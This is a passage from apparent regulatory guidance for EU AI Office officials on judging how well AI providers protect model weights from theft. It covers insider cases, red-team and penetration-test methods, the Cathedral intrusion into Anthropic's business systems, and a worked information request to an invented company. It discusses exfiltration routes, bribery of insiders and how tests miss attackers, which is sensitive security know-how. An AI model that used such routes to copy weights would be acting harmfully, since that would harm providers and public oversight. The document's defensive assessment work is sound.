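The case is therefore poor evidence of what a state can do with an insider, but it is still worrying. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge, who found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, it went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with far more security staff than most. Someone with professional training would presumably have been harder to catch.

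### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations and that his trial will start on 20 January 2027. Everything below about his conduct is an allegation.

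The earliest trace would be in the history of an office productivity tool. The blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the BBC, dates the employee's questions to the tool about meeting rooms and executives' meetings to between 17 August and 16 September. The first came six weeks before he allegedly installed the device. But many honest employees look up meeting rooms, so an alert on such questions would have produced mostly false alarms.

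Camera footage showed the employee near the conference room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use the room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera of its own until OpenAI found the listening device and added one. On 5 October, footage showed him checking behind the television.

Weight-access logs would probably have contained no evidence against him, since OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The Code's rule on background checks may not have covered him either, because he worked on the product team and the rule applies to people with access to weights or to the systems that control that access. An agent without such access could still use a microphone to learn who has it and how it works.

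It is unclear whether a state was involved. Prosecutors have described frequent messages between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The defence replies that the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now".

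### North Korean workers under false identities

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state. The workers apply under stolen or borrowed identities. Helpers in the employer's country receive the work laptops and keep them online so that the workers seem to be there. Christina Chapman, who ran such a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

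KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, published an account of its own case in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, a background check and calls to references. The background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The photo was a stock picture altered with AI.

Activity on a work laptop exposed a new KnowBe4 employee as an impostor. On the evening of 15 July 2024, soon after the laptop arrived, security software detected someone loading malware onto it. KnowBe4's staff cut the laptop off within about half an hour and found that the worker had not obtained any company data. An earlier clue was that the laptop's delivery address was not where he supposedly lived. Handing over the first laptop in person, after comparing the employee's face with their passport, would stop many of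 these workers before they could sign in.

Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows a state getting people past vetting, and the state did so many times. Most of the workers wanted salaries, and an AI provider would probably not let a new remote employee access its weights. Still, the record of a completed background check may describe someone other than the person doing the job, so the AI Office should ask how the provider confirmed each person's identity.

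### Limiting what one person can do

A state can recruit a genuine employee instead of planting someone with a false identity. It can offer money, appeal to loyalty or threaten relatives who live within its reach. An engineer who passed every check honestly in 2024 could begin working for a foreign intelligence service in 2026, and the vetting file would stay the same. Frequent checks and a workplace where people can safely report threats make recruitment somewhat harder, but a provider can't rule it out.

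It can reduce what such a person is able to do. Suppose again that 2 of 2,000 employees are agents, and that the provider gives access to the weights without regard to who they are:

| People with access | Chance that at least one agent has access | Chance that both agents have access |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 19% | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.01% |

Reducing access from 200 people to 20 lowers the chance that a spy can reach the weights from 19% to 2%, even if the company can't identify who the spy is. If two people must also approve every copy, the last column applies. The real chances are higher because a state will target people with access, and it may need only a published list of a company's engineers to start. It might also find a way around the second approval, but each extra person it approaches might report it.

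The AI Office can test this by asking the provider for a table that lists, for each role, how many people hold it, how much of a model one of them could copy alone, and which control would stop them. The table may show that a cluster administrator can switch off the approval software, or that the person who runs the key service can unlock any model. If either of them can also delete the logs, the provider depends entirely on that person's honesty. A recent background check is a poor reason to accept this in a plan that lists state attackers as a threat.

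## Reading red-team and penetration-test findings

A provider's table of who can copy the weights, and what would stop each of them, is only the provider's own description. The most direct way to check it is to hire testers to try to copy the weights. If they reach the weights, that proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of security, because paid testers work under limits of time, money and law that don't bind a state attacker.

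AI companies often use "red-teaming" to mean attempts to make a model misbehave, for example by talking it into giving dangerous instructions. Here it means test attacks on the company's own computers, buildings and staff. If the AI Office asks only for "red-team results", it could receive results about chatbot answers and nothing about theft.

### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and bounties

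In a vulnerability scan, software checks machines for known problems such as missing updates. In a penetration test, people try to exploit the weaknesses they find, usually in one agreed system. A red team gets an objective, such as copying a harmless marker file stored next to the model's weights, and chooses how to reach it. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and pays them for what they find.

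| Test | What happens | Do the defenders know? | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software compares machines with a list of known flaws | Usually | Unknown flaws, stolen accounts, machines missing from the list |
| Penetration test | People try to break into an agreed system | Often | Routes through other systems or through staff |
| Red-team exercise | A team pursues an objective by any permitted route | Only a few of them, if any | Forbidden routes, and attackers with more time or skill |
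| Bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws and earn a reward for each | They know about the programme, but not who is testing when | Systems outsiders may not test, and how hard anyone looked |

Companies use the terms "red team" and "penetration test" loosely, and some firms sell little more than a vulnerability scan as a "penetration test", so a report's description of its method is a better guide to the work done than its title.

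### How the EU tests its banks

The EU already has detailed rules for realistic attack tests, but they apply to finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, which are red-team exercises modelled on the attackers each firm is likely to face. The details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU, a testing framework hosted by the European Central Bank (ECB). Neither binds AI providers, but both are useful for comparison. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is open to organisations of any type, size or sector.

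A test begins with scoping, in which the bank selects the critical functions that the testers will attack and the authority overseeing the test validates the key documents. For an AI provider, the equivalent functions would be storing, training and running the models. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, because security staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual.

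In the next phase, threat intelligence, an outside company typically spends about four weeks finding the points where an attacker could get in and working out who might attack and how. The testers base their attack plan on its report. If the report on an AI provider described only criminal groups, the rest of the exercise would provide little evidence of whether the provider could withstand an attack by a state, even if the testers did their job well.

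The attack phase runs for at least 12 weeks on the bank's live systems. The testers research the bank, break in, move towards more valuable systems and try to reach the agreed targets. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a piece of information or an account on the internal network, provided the authority agrees. A leg-up saves time that a patient attacker would spend. But if testers reach the weights from an account the provider gave them, they have shown a weakness inside the network, but not that an outsider could get in.

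Afterwards, the testers and the defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together. They also hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming, within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for these exercises allows them to discuss alternative scenarios and anything the testers could not test. An AI provider could use this exercise to work through what a bribed administrator of its key service could have done.

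The bank then submits a summary and a remediation plan. According to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*, the plan lists the fixes, the staff responsible and a risk analysis for any weakness that remains. Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements.

The ECB states that a TIBER-EU test has no "pass or fail", so a bank can get this attestation even if the testers reached every target. A company that claims to have "passed" such a test is describing it wrongly.

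The European Commission also strongly encourages authorities to keep officials who manage a bank's test from supervising that bank during the test. The AI Office would have trouble copying this separation because it both reads providers' test reports and can start the process that leads to a fine. A provider that expects its findings to be used against it has a reason to commission easier tests. The AI Office would probably get better evidence over time if it gave providers credit for finding serious problems and fixing them promptly.

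### What Appendix 4.5 requires

The Code is much less specific. Its Appendix 4.5, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" from signatories but doesn't define "frequent". It sets no minimum test length and doesn't require outside testers, secrecy or a retest.

The stated purpose of the red-teaming, to validate "network and physical access management" and identify security gaps, is more demanding than the method. A provider whose testers only work remotely has therefore not checked everything the clause covers. If its Security Goal names OC4 attackers, the provider should also be able to explain how its tests relate to them.

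A separate clause calls for "competitive bug bounty programs" covering public-facing endpoints, again "as appropriate". Public-facing endpoints are company systems that anyone on the internet can contact, such as a login page. Model weights shouldn't be stored on them, so a bounty mostly tests the outer defences. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since few reports may mean that the software is secure, that the rewards are too low, or that the rules exclude the interesting systems. The appendix also requires secure channels for third parties to report security problems, which helps when someone finds a flaw outside the bounty's rules.

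### What to request

A provider may summarise a test in one sentence: "In 2026, an external red team was unable to obtain model weights." Each of the following items could change how much that sentence is worth:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Objective | If nobody asked the testers to reach the weights, their failure to do so means nothing |
| Rules of engagement | These set the permitted methods, the hours, and when the testers had to stop |
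| Exclusions | Every excluded system or method remains untested |
| Staff and days spent | Two people for a week can't imitate a large team working for a year |
| Starting access | Testers may have started on the public internet or with an engineer's account |
| Paths tried | A list of failed routes, with the control that stopped each one, is evidence about those controls |
| Detection times | The testers' first action, the first alert and the first response are three different moments |
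| Open findings | A weakness that the provider has accepted or postponed is still available to an attacker |
| Retest results | These show whether a repair stopped the same attack |

Detection times are most useful alongside the speed at which data can leave. If the testers reached the marker file on day 30 and the defenders noticed on day 42, a real thief would have had 12 days to copy the model. At 10 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about nine days, so the thief would have finished. At only one megabit per second, about an eighth of the model would have left, which might be tolerable.

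As with outside reviews, the AI Office should ask for a list of every test, including those the provider stopped early.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A single successful attack is enough to show that a route to the weights exists, and the report describes that route. A failed attack shows only that those particular testers didn't find a usable route in the time they had.

Suppose three independent exercises have all failed to reach the weights. If each had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of three failures would be (1 − *p*)³. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, which is the 95% upper bound on *p*. The true rate may be far lower, but three failures can't rule out a success rate above 50%.

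More tests lower the bound slowly:

| Tests, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Large banks must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), although the ECB can change the interval (ECB, 2025). At one test every three years, ten tests would take 27 years, and by then the bank would have replaced most of the systems it tested first. The tests may also not be independent. If the same firm uses the same methods three times, the tests provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one independent test than three.

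Even a low success rate is dangerous when the attacker can try again. If a state made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a good defence might stop all of them for the same reason. But a leading cyber power could keep trying, given RAND's estimate of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each.

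These figures apply only to attackers like the testers. Five people working for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks, about 1% of the 5,200 available to RAND's OC4 attacker, which has 100 people for a year. Even the Code's non-state attacker, with ten people, could put in more than twice as much labour as the testers in three months. Giving testers inside information and leg-ups makes up for some of this difference, but not for routes they weren't allowed to try.

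Those routes include several that a state would probably consider early. Testers can't threaten an engineer's family, and few companies would let them offer real bribes. They need a supplier's permission before attacking its systems. They rarely have an unknown software flaw to use on one client, whereas a state may have a collection. Physical entry is sometimes possible. The ECB lists in-person ruses and sending people into the organisation under a false pretext among the activities that need legal review, but many ordinary tests leave these out.

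When a provider has to exclude an attack step from a test, it can still test part of the attack by assuming that step worked. It gives the testers an engineer's account, as if they had bribed her, or control of one server, as if they had used an unknown flaw. The test shows how much a bribed engineer could take, though not how likely the bribe was to succeed. For state attackers, how much they could take is usually more useful to know. A provider that names OC4 in its Security Goal should have at least one such test.

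### Five months inside a federal agency

The US agency CISA also runs red-team exercises against American organisations and publishes some of the results. Its July 2024 report, one of the most useful for comparison, covers an exercise that began in early 2023 against an unnamed federal agency. CISA's team imitated a state operation over a long period without warning the target's defenders.

The team got in through a web server that lacked a security update and took over the surrounding part of the network, which ran the Solaris operating system. The team couldn't get from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no usable passwords. If the exercise had ended then, the team could have accurately reported that the Windows network's defenses had kept it out.

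But the team was also sending phishing emails, and one of them gave it direct access to the Windows network. There it found unprotected administrator passwords and used them to take control of the whole Windows environment. It then moved into the network of a partner organisation that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders didn't detect the team during this phase, which lasted about five months.

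The published account describes the starting access, the routes tried, which one failed and the failure to detect the intrusion, so a reader can judge what the exercise showed. It also shows how slowly an organisation can respond to a finding. CISA's team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an existing update. Exploit code for the flaw was public by about then.

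The case is strong evidence about one agency in 2023, but AI companies may have better or worse security, so it is only weak evidence about them. It does suggest that a 12-week attack phase is rather short for imitating a state.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

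Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which included business contacts and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into the company's own software before they turned to its suppliers' products. Twelve hours is therefore a fair figure for the route that worked, but it leaves out the earlier failed attempts.

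The two companies disagree about what the entry means. Cathedral's draft report presents it as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Each company has an interest in its own account. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

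The most neutral assessment so far comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Washington Post's request. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that outside applications are a difficult risk for companies in general, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it, and has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws.

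Cathedral proved that this route into the business systems existed, but not that it led any further. Cathedral reached no weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because no public account says that it was trying to reach them, or what separated those IT systems from the weight stores. The AI Office could ask Anthropic whether any account, password or network connection in the affected systems would have helped an intruder get closer to the weights. A spy could also use Slack messages and meeting transcripts to work out which employees to approach.

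Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. That is a much better result than the federal agency's. But "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed, so the AI Office should request the time of each step and each alert.

Suppliers also played a part in another Anthropic incident. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how outsiders got to use a restricted model, and attributes this to weaknesses in third-party tools. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but a provider that excludes every supplier from its red-team tests would have missed the kind of route that worked in both cases.

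### How AI changes the value of a test

Anthropic's investigations show why older tests are losing value. In November 2025, the company disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The operation relied on abilities that, according to Anthropic, AI models had lacked or had only in a much weaker form a year earlier, so a red-team exercise from 2024 could not have imitated it.

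The non-state attacker described in the Code would spend at most €1 million. A provider that withstood a test with that budget in early 2025 can't assume it would withstand an attack with the same budget now.

AI agents also help testers. A team with 240 working days that needs two days to check each possible route by hand can check 120 routes. If AI agents do most of the work and a person spends only a quarter of a day on each route, the team can check 960 in the same number of working days. Finding no way in after checking 960 routes is better evidence of security than finding none after 120. But attackers can save the same time by using AI agents, so the provider is not necessarily safer than before.

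The AI Office should count those 960 attempts as one test, perhaps a very thorough one. Putting them into the upper-bound formula would give a success rate below about 0.3%, but the formula assumes independent tests, and the agents share a model, its habits and its blind spots. If the model overlooks a backup server's remote-management port, running it a thousand times may not help much. The AI Office should also ask which model the testers used and with what restrictions, because a public model that refuses some hacking tasks is a poor substitute for an unrestricted one. An AI provider can run a better test than most companies because it can use its own strongest model to attack its systems.

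Findings also go out of date faster. In a newsletter summary of a 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike, Hiner writes that attackers targeted 88% of known flaws within two days. The percentage presumably covers only flaws that attackers used, since they never use most published flaws. Even so, a provider that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks to a flaw that had not been listed anywhere when its testers finished.

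A successful attack therefore remains good evidence of a weakness until the same attack fails in a retest, even if the report is two years old. A failed attack is evidence only about the systems, software versions and attack tools of its time, so the banks' three-year interval is much too long for a company that builds new clusters and releases new models every few months. With AI, a provider could cheaply repeat the automated part of a test after each major change and show the AI Office a dated series of results. The series could also include the slower human exercises run in between, which cover bribery scenarios, physical entry and anything else the AI agents can't try.

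## A worked request and how to weigh the answers

Corvane is an invented AI company, and every fact about it below is made up. It has signed the Code and sells one model with systemic risk. It finished training the model on 20 April 2026 and released it on 15 September. The AI Office writes to it on 1 December, and by the end of the exchange it will know this:

- Corvane keeps the weights on six clusters, A to F. Its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers A to D, for the year to 31 March 2026.
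- 61 people can read the weights, and Corvane has vetted 55 of them.
- Corvane deletes access logs after 180 days.
- Four outside testers attacked its systems for 30 days in January and February 2026 and reached no weights. The rules excluded insiders and suppliers.
- Its Security Goal names "well-resourced non-state groups" and nobody else.

A company with this record could honestly call itself audited and tested. The request has to find out what that is worth.

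The letter opens with its legal basis, Article 91(1), and its purpose, which is to assess whether Corvane protects this model against theft as Article 55(1)(d) requires. It also gives the deadlines and the possible fines. The items are ordered so that each answer helps the official judge the next. For example, the official needs a list of the clusters to tell whether an audit covered enough, and needs to know which attacker Corvane has in mind to tell whether a test was hard enough.

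### The claim and the attacker

> Item 1. Describe the attackers that Corvane intends its protection of the weights to stop, either by RAND tier or by their staff, time and budget. List the other attackers Corvane expects, including states, and explain why the Security Goal leaves them out. Name the document that supports each statement.

This item is necessary because nobody can assess whether protection is "adequate" without naming an attacker. The AI Office already has the Security Goal from the Model Report, so the item focuses on what the goal omits. An adequate answer names a tier of attacker and explains which controls protect against it. "We have never assessed state attackers" would also be adequate because it is clear and the Office can act on it, but "sophisticated attackers" would be too vague.

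Corvane repeats its goal and adds that an attack by a state is "possible, but beyond what a company can plan for". This weakens its position because it is hard to distinguish an attacker Corvane considers possible from one it expects.

Even if Corvane is right about states, its Security Goal is deficient because it doesn't mention insider threats. Measure 6.1, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every Security Goal to include them.

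### Scope and inventory

> Item 2. List every place where Corvane or anyone else has held a full or partial copy of the weights since 20 April 2026. Cover all versions of the model, including any without safety training. For each place, give a code name, its use, its operator, the dates it held a copy, and the audits and tests that covered it. Explain how Corvane searched for unregistered copies.

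The AI Office needs the whole list because one forgotten copy can make the protection of all the others useless. It asks for all versions because they generally count as part of the model under the Code's glossary, including those with few or no safety measures. A thief who stole one of those wouldn't have to remove the safety measures.

The reader can check the list for gaps against the five settings where RAND thinks models need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access through an API, and installations run by another organisation. An adequate answer has an entry for each setting or states that Corvane has no copy there. It doesn't need street addresses.

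| Cluster | Use | Operator | In the SOC 2 report? | In the red-team test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Customer requests | Corvane | Yes | Yes |
| C | Internal use | Corvane | Yes | Yes |
| D | Backup | Corvane | Yes | Yes |
| E | Training | Corvane | No | Yes |
| F | Research | Outside company | No | No, because the rules excluded suppliers |

Corvane adds that it has no installations at other organisations' sites. It doesn't explain how it searched for unregistered copies, so that part of the answer is incomplete.

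### Existing reports in full

> Item 3. Provide every audit report, security review and attack test since 1 January 2025 that concerns a place in item 2, including any that Corvane ended early. Attach the contract or rules that set the scope of each, and list the findings that remain open. Omit instructions for exploiting any weakness that Corvane has not yet repaired.

The AI Office needs full reports because a summary can leave out the exceptions and exclusions. An adequate answer includes each report in full, except for the exploit instructions, and identifies any type of report that doesn't exist. Corvane sends the SOC 2 report and the red-team report, and states that nobody has independently reviewed the security of its model weights.

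The rules of the red-team test limit what the result can prove. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and for tests of insider threats. Corvane's testers had no design documents and couldn't play an insider, so their test fell short of that benchmark regardless of its result.

### Log queries and insider figures

The first draft of the next item is overbroad:

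> Provide all access logs for all Corvane systems since 1 January 2025, and all documents about employees who may pose a security risk.

Most of those systems have never held weights, and Corvane has deleted most of the logs. The second half is worse. Nobody could say when Corvane had complied with it, and it invites the company to send personnel files on people whom nobody suspects. The repaired version asks for two tables:

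> Item 4. For each cluster in item 2, list every time an account read weight files, as far back as the logs go. For each read, give the time, the amount of data, and codes for the account and the approver. Mark every read without a matching approval. Attach the query used to produce the list. Answer within ten working days, and keep the underlying logs until the AI Office has finished with them.

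> Item 5. For the first day of each month since May 2026, state how many people could read the weights or give themselves that access. Split the figure by cluster and by employer, and state how many of these people Corvane had vetted and when. Do not include names.

The AI Office needs the log table to check whether the approval rule worked in practice, and the headcount to know how many people the rule has to restrain. An adequate answer includes any rows that look bad for Corvane, such as unmatched reads. If the table has no unmatched reads, it is credible only if the query shows that Corvane didn't filter any out.

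Item 4 has the shortest deadline. On 1 December, Corvane's oldest logs date from 4 June. If Corvane took 30 days to answer and kept deleting old logs, it would lose those up to early July. The European Commission's text of Article 91 gives no explicit power to make a provider preserve records, so the deadline has a clearer legal basis than the instruction to keep the logs.

Records from the weights' first 45 days are already missing. The Code warns in one of its recitals that information leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company notices the incident. Corvane's retention period makes such a loss likely.

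Corvane reports 2,140 reads on clusters A to E, each approved by a second person. It sends nothing for F because the operator keeps those logs and the contract gives Corvane no right to see them. Corvane counts 61 people with access, and the six it hasn't vetted all work for F's operator. The total is not a failing in itself. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

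### Follow-up on contradictions

A second letter deals with answers that don't fit together.

> Item 6. The Model Report of 15 September states that everyone with access to the weights has passed a background check. The answer to item 5 gives the number who have passed as 55 of 61 people. When did the other six receive access, who approved it, and how much of the model can each of them copy alone?

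The request is necessary because one of the two statements must be wrong, and the AI Office can't rely on either until it knows which. The AI Office asks for dates and facts, and Corvane is free to explain the discrepancy. The explanation may be harmless. For example, someone may have drafted that part of the Model Report before F opened. An adequate answer includes the six dates, a correction to the wrong document and a description of what the six people can do. A reply that Corvane is reviewing its vetting process would not answer the question.

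Three gaps in the answers look moderate separately but are more serious together because they all involve F: two clusters without an audit, six people without a check and a test that left out suppliers. Somebody who works for F's operator could perhaps copy the whole model from a cluster that no auditor or tester has examined, and Corvane would have no log of it.

### What each artifact supports

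| Artifact | What it shows here | What it leaves open | Highest attacker tier it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Goal | Corvane planned for outside non-state groups | Insiders, states, and whether any control works | None, because it only states an aim |
| Registry of copies | Six known places | Copies that nobody registered | None by itself |
| SOC 2 report | Ordinary controls worked at A to D in the year to 31 March | E, F, and everything since Corvane finished the model | OC2, at four clusters |
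| Log table | A second person approved every recorded read at A to E since 4 June | F, the first 45 days, and reads that bypassed the logs | OC3, but only for an insider acting alone at A to E |
| Insider figures | 55 of 61 people passed a check | The six at F, and anyone recruited after the check | OC3 at most, and weakly |
| Red-team report | Four people found no way in from outside in 30 days | Insiders, suppliers, F, and more patient attackers | OC2, at A to E |

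The red-team result is rated only OC2 because the test involved too little work. Four people working for 30 days put in 120 person-days, whereas the Code's non-state attacker, with ten people working for three months, could put in about 900.

A thief can choose the weakest route, so neither the highest entry in the last column nor the column's average gives the overall result. RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories and warns that strength against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. Corvane has some evidence about stolen passwords and software flaws, hardly any about bribery, and none about attacks through suppliers. At F, no artifact supports protection against any tier.

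### Five artifacts and one description

Apart from the Security Goal, Corvane has sent five artifacts. All five depend on management's own description of where the weights are, so they support one another less than they seem to. One of them, the registry, is that description. Management used it to write the system description for the SOC 2 auditor and to give the testers their targets. Engineers ran the log query on the clusters listed in the registry, and the personnel department counted the people who can reach those clusters. If someone had copied the weights to a seventh cluster in May and never registered it, all five artifacts would look the same.

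Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the registry omits a copy. If five independent checks each had an even chance of finding such a copy, and none found one, that chance would fall to about 0.3%. But a check that looks only at registered places can't find an unregistered copy, so five checks of that kind would leave the chance at 10%.

The artifacts do add to one another on other questions. The auditor and the log table, for instance, provide partly separate evidence about approvals at A to D. They just can't confirm the list they both started from. For that, the AI Office needs a record that other people made for another purpose, and the second letter can ask for one:

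> Item 7. List every company that Corvane has paid for data-centre space, computing or storage since 20 April 2026, and the capacity Corvane bought from each. State whether each company's machines have held weights.

This item is necessary to test the registry, on which everything else depends. Suppliers expect to be paid, so accountants record these payments even if an engineer forgets to update the registry. An adequate answer matches every large payment to a cluster in item 2 or explains what the machines are used for instead. It would still not reveal a copy on a server that Corvane owns, so searching Corvane's own storage remains useful.

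Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which gives it a source of evidence that doesn't go through management. One engineer's message about a seventh cluster could outweigh all five artifacts, provided the Office can confirm it.

### Findings for OC3, OC4 and OC5

**Corvane has not shown protection against OC3.** It has fair evidence that five clusters are protected against a lone insider and less capable outsiders. It has no evidence for cluster F, and nobody has tested its security against a team of the size the Code describes. Corvane can't count an unexamined cluster as safe. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about whether security measures work, including the possibility that someone circumvents or switches them off.

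Deleting the weights from F would be the quickest improvement. The missing logs and checks there would then matter only for the period before the deletion. Corvane would next need an audit that includes E, and a test lasting several months in which the testers know the system's design and may start from an employee's or supplier's account. If the testers failed to reach the weights, the finding could change to "probably protected against most OC3 attackers". If they reached them, it would change to "not protected", which is a much stronger finding than "not shown".

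This finding has the most immediate consequences, because every signatory's goal must cover at least insiders and outside groups of this strength. The finding could justify an evaluation or binding measures if Corvane doesn't act.

**The answers provide no evidence of security against OC4 attackers.** A larger SOC 2 audit or six more background checks would not change this. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack routes likely infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so even an excellent test against criminals would omit those routes. Relevant evidence would be close to RAND's SL4 benchmark: hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, monitoring logs that hardware protects from tampering, repeated attempts to extract the weights, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies. A specific conclusion from reviewers with security clearances would help most. Whether Corvane must produce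 such evidence depends on whether its Security Goal has to include states, as its answer to item 1 suggests.

**There is no evidence for OC5.** The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires an isolated facility at this level, so an official can quickly test a claim to meet it by asking where the facility is. A company that does research on rented machines that another firm controls doesn't have one.

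The finding could change only if Corvane built such a facility, cut its network off from the outside, and let an outside team measure how fast data can leave. Where the network links two sites, the draft also calls for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that one supplier's flaw doesn't expose the traffic. Even then, doubts about staff vetting and current chips would remain. A lack of OC5 evidence alone is not a reason to find that Corvane has broken the law.

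### Common errors

Some assessments wrongly treat a certificate as proof of security, usually with a word such as "therefore", as in "Corvane has a clean SOC 2 report and its weights are therefore secure." It is safer to name the control, the place and the period, as in "An auditor found that access approvals worked at clusters A to D in the year to 31 March." If the writer can't give those three details, the certificate probably doesn't support the claim.

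Others treat the lack of a known breach as proof that none happened. Corvane writes that it is "not aware of any theft of model weights", and this may well be true. But it has no logs from before 4 June and none at all from F, so it could hardly know of a theft in those gaps. It knows only that it found no unapproved read at five clusters in about six months. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The word "theft" is also too narrow. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights as well as their transfer, so the AI Office should ask about both.

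Evidence can also be older than the model. The test ended in February and the audit period ended on 31 March, but the model wasn't finished until 20 April. Both reports therefore cover the systems before they held the finished model, which is more valuable than what they held then and may attract stronger attackers. The same problem can return after release. If Corvane gives the model new tools that materially change what it can do, it must update its Model Report, but the Code doesn't explicitly require a new attack test with that update. A reader should check the date of the last test as well as the date of the report.

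The last error is to collect detail that helps a thief more than the assessor. A typical example is a spreadsheet with one row per cluster and columns for the address, the administrators' names and the unrepaired weaknesses. Each column might look reasonable alone, but an attacker who had all three would know where to go, whom to approach and what to try. Before adding a column, the official should ask which finding would change without it. For Corvane, the address of F would not change any finding, but the fact that another company operates F changes the OC3 finding.

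### Summaries, inspection and full copies

When dangerous details matter to a finding, officials can accept a summary, inspect the record on the provider's own systems under supervision, or take a full copy.

| Form | What the assessor loses | Where it suits Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Any way to check it, and whatever its author left out | Monthly headcounts, status of repairs |
| Inspection on the provider's systems | A copy to reread, search or show to colleagues, and privacy about what interests the assessor | Network diagrams, open weaknesses, the key to the account codes |
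| Full copy | Sight of the live system, and control over the risk of a leak once others hold the copy | SOC 2 report, rules of the red-team test, log table |

A summary is the safest form of evidence but also the weakest. If Corvane had summarised its vetting as "over 90% complete", that would have been true (55 of 61 people), but nobody would have learned that the other six all work at one cluster. Officials can reduce this loss by asking for breakdowns in advance, but they can only ask for the ones they think of.

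Inspection lets officials follow a lead from one record to the next, but if a new question comes up a month later, they have only their notes. Corvane can also see which records they open and could use this to prepare for the next letter. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission make a provider switch off such tracking during a formal model evaluation, but it has no similar rule for a viewing that the two sides arrange under Article 91. Officials can partly hide their interest by opening more records than they need.

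A full copy is the best evidence if the case later goes to court, because the judges can read what the officials read. But a copy of the approval settings from 1 December doesn't show a change made on 2 December, and an export may lack the search tools that made the original understandable. The Commission also has to protect the copy for as long as it keeps it.

The forms work well together. For F, officials could inspect the network diagram at Corvane's office, work out whether the operator's staff can reach the weights on their own, and copy only the page that shows it.
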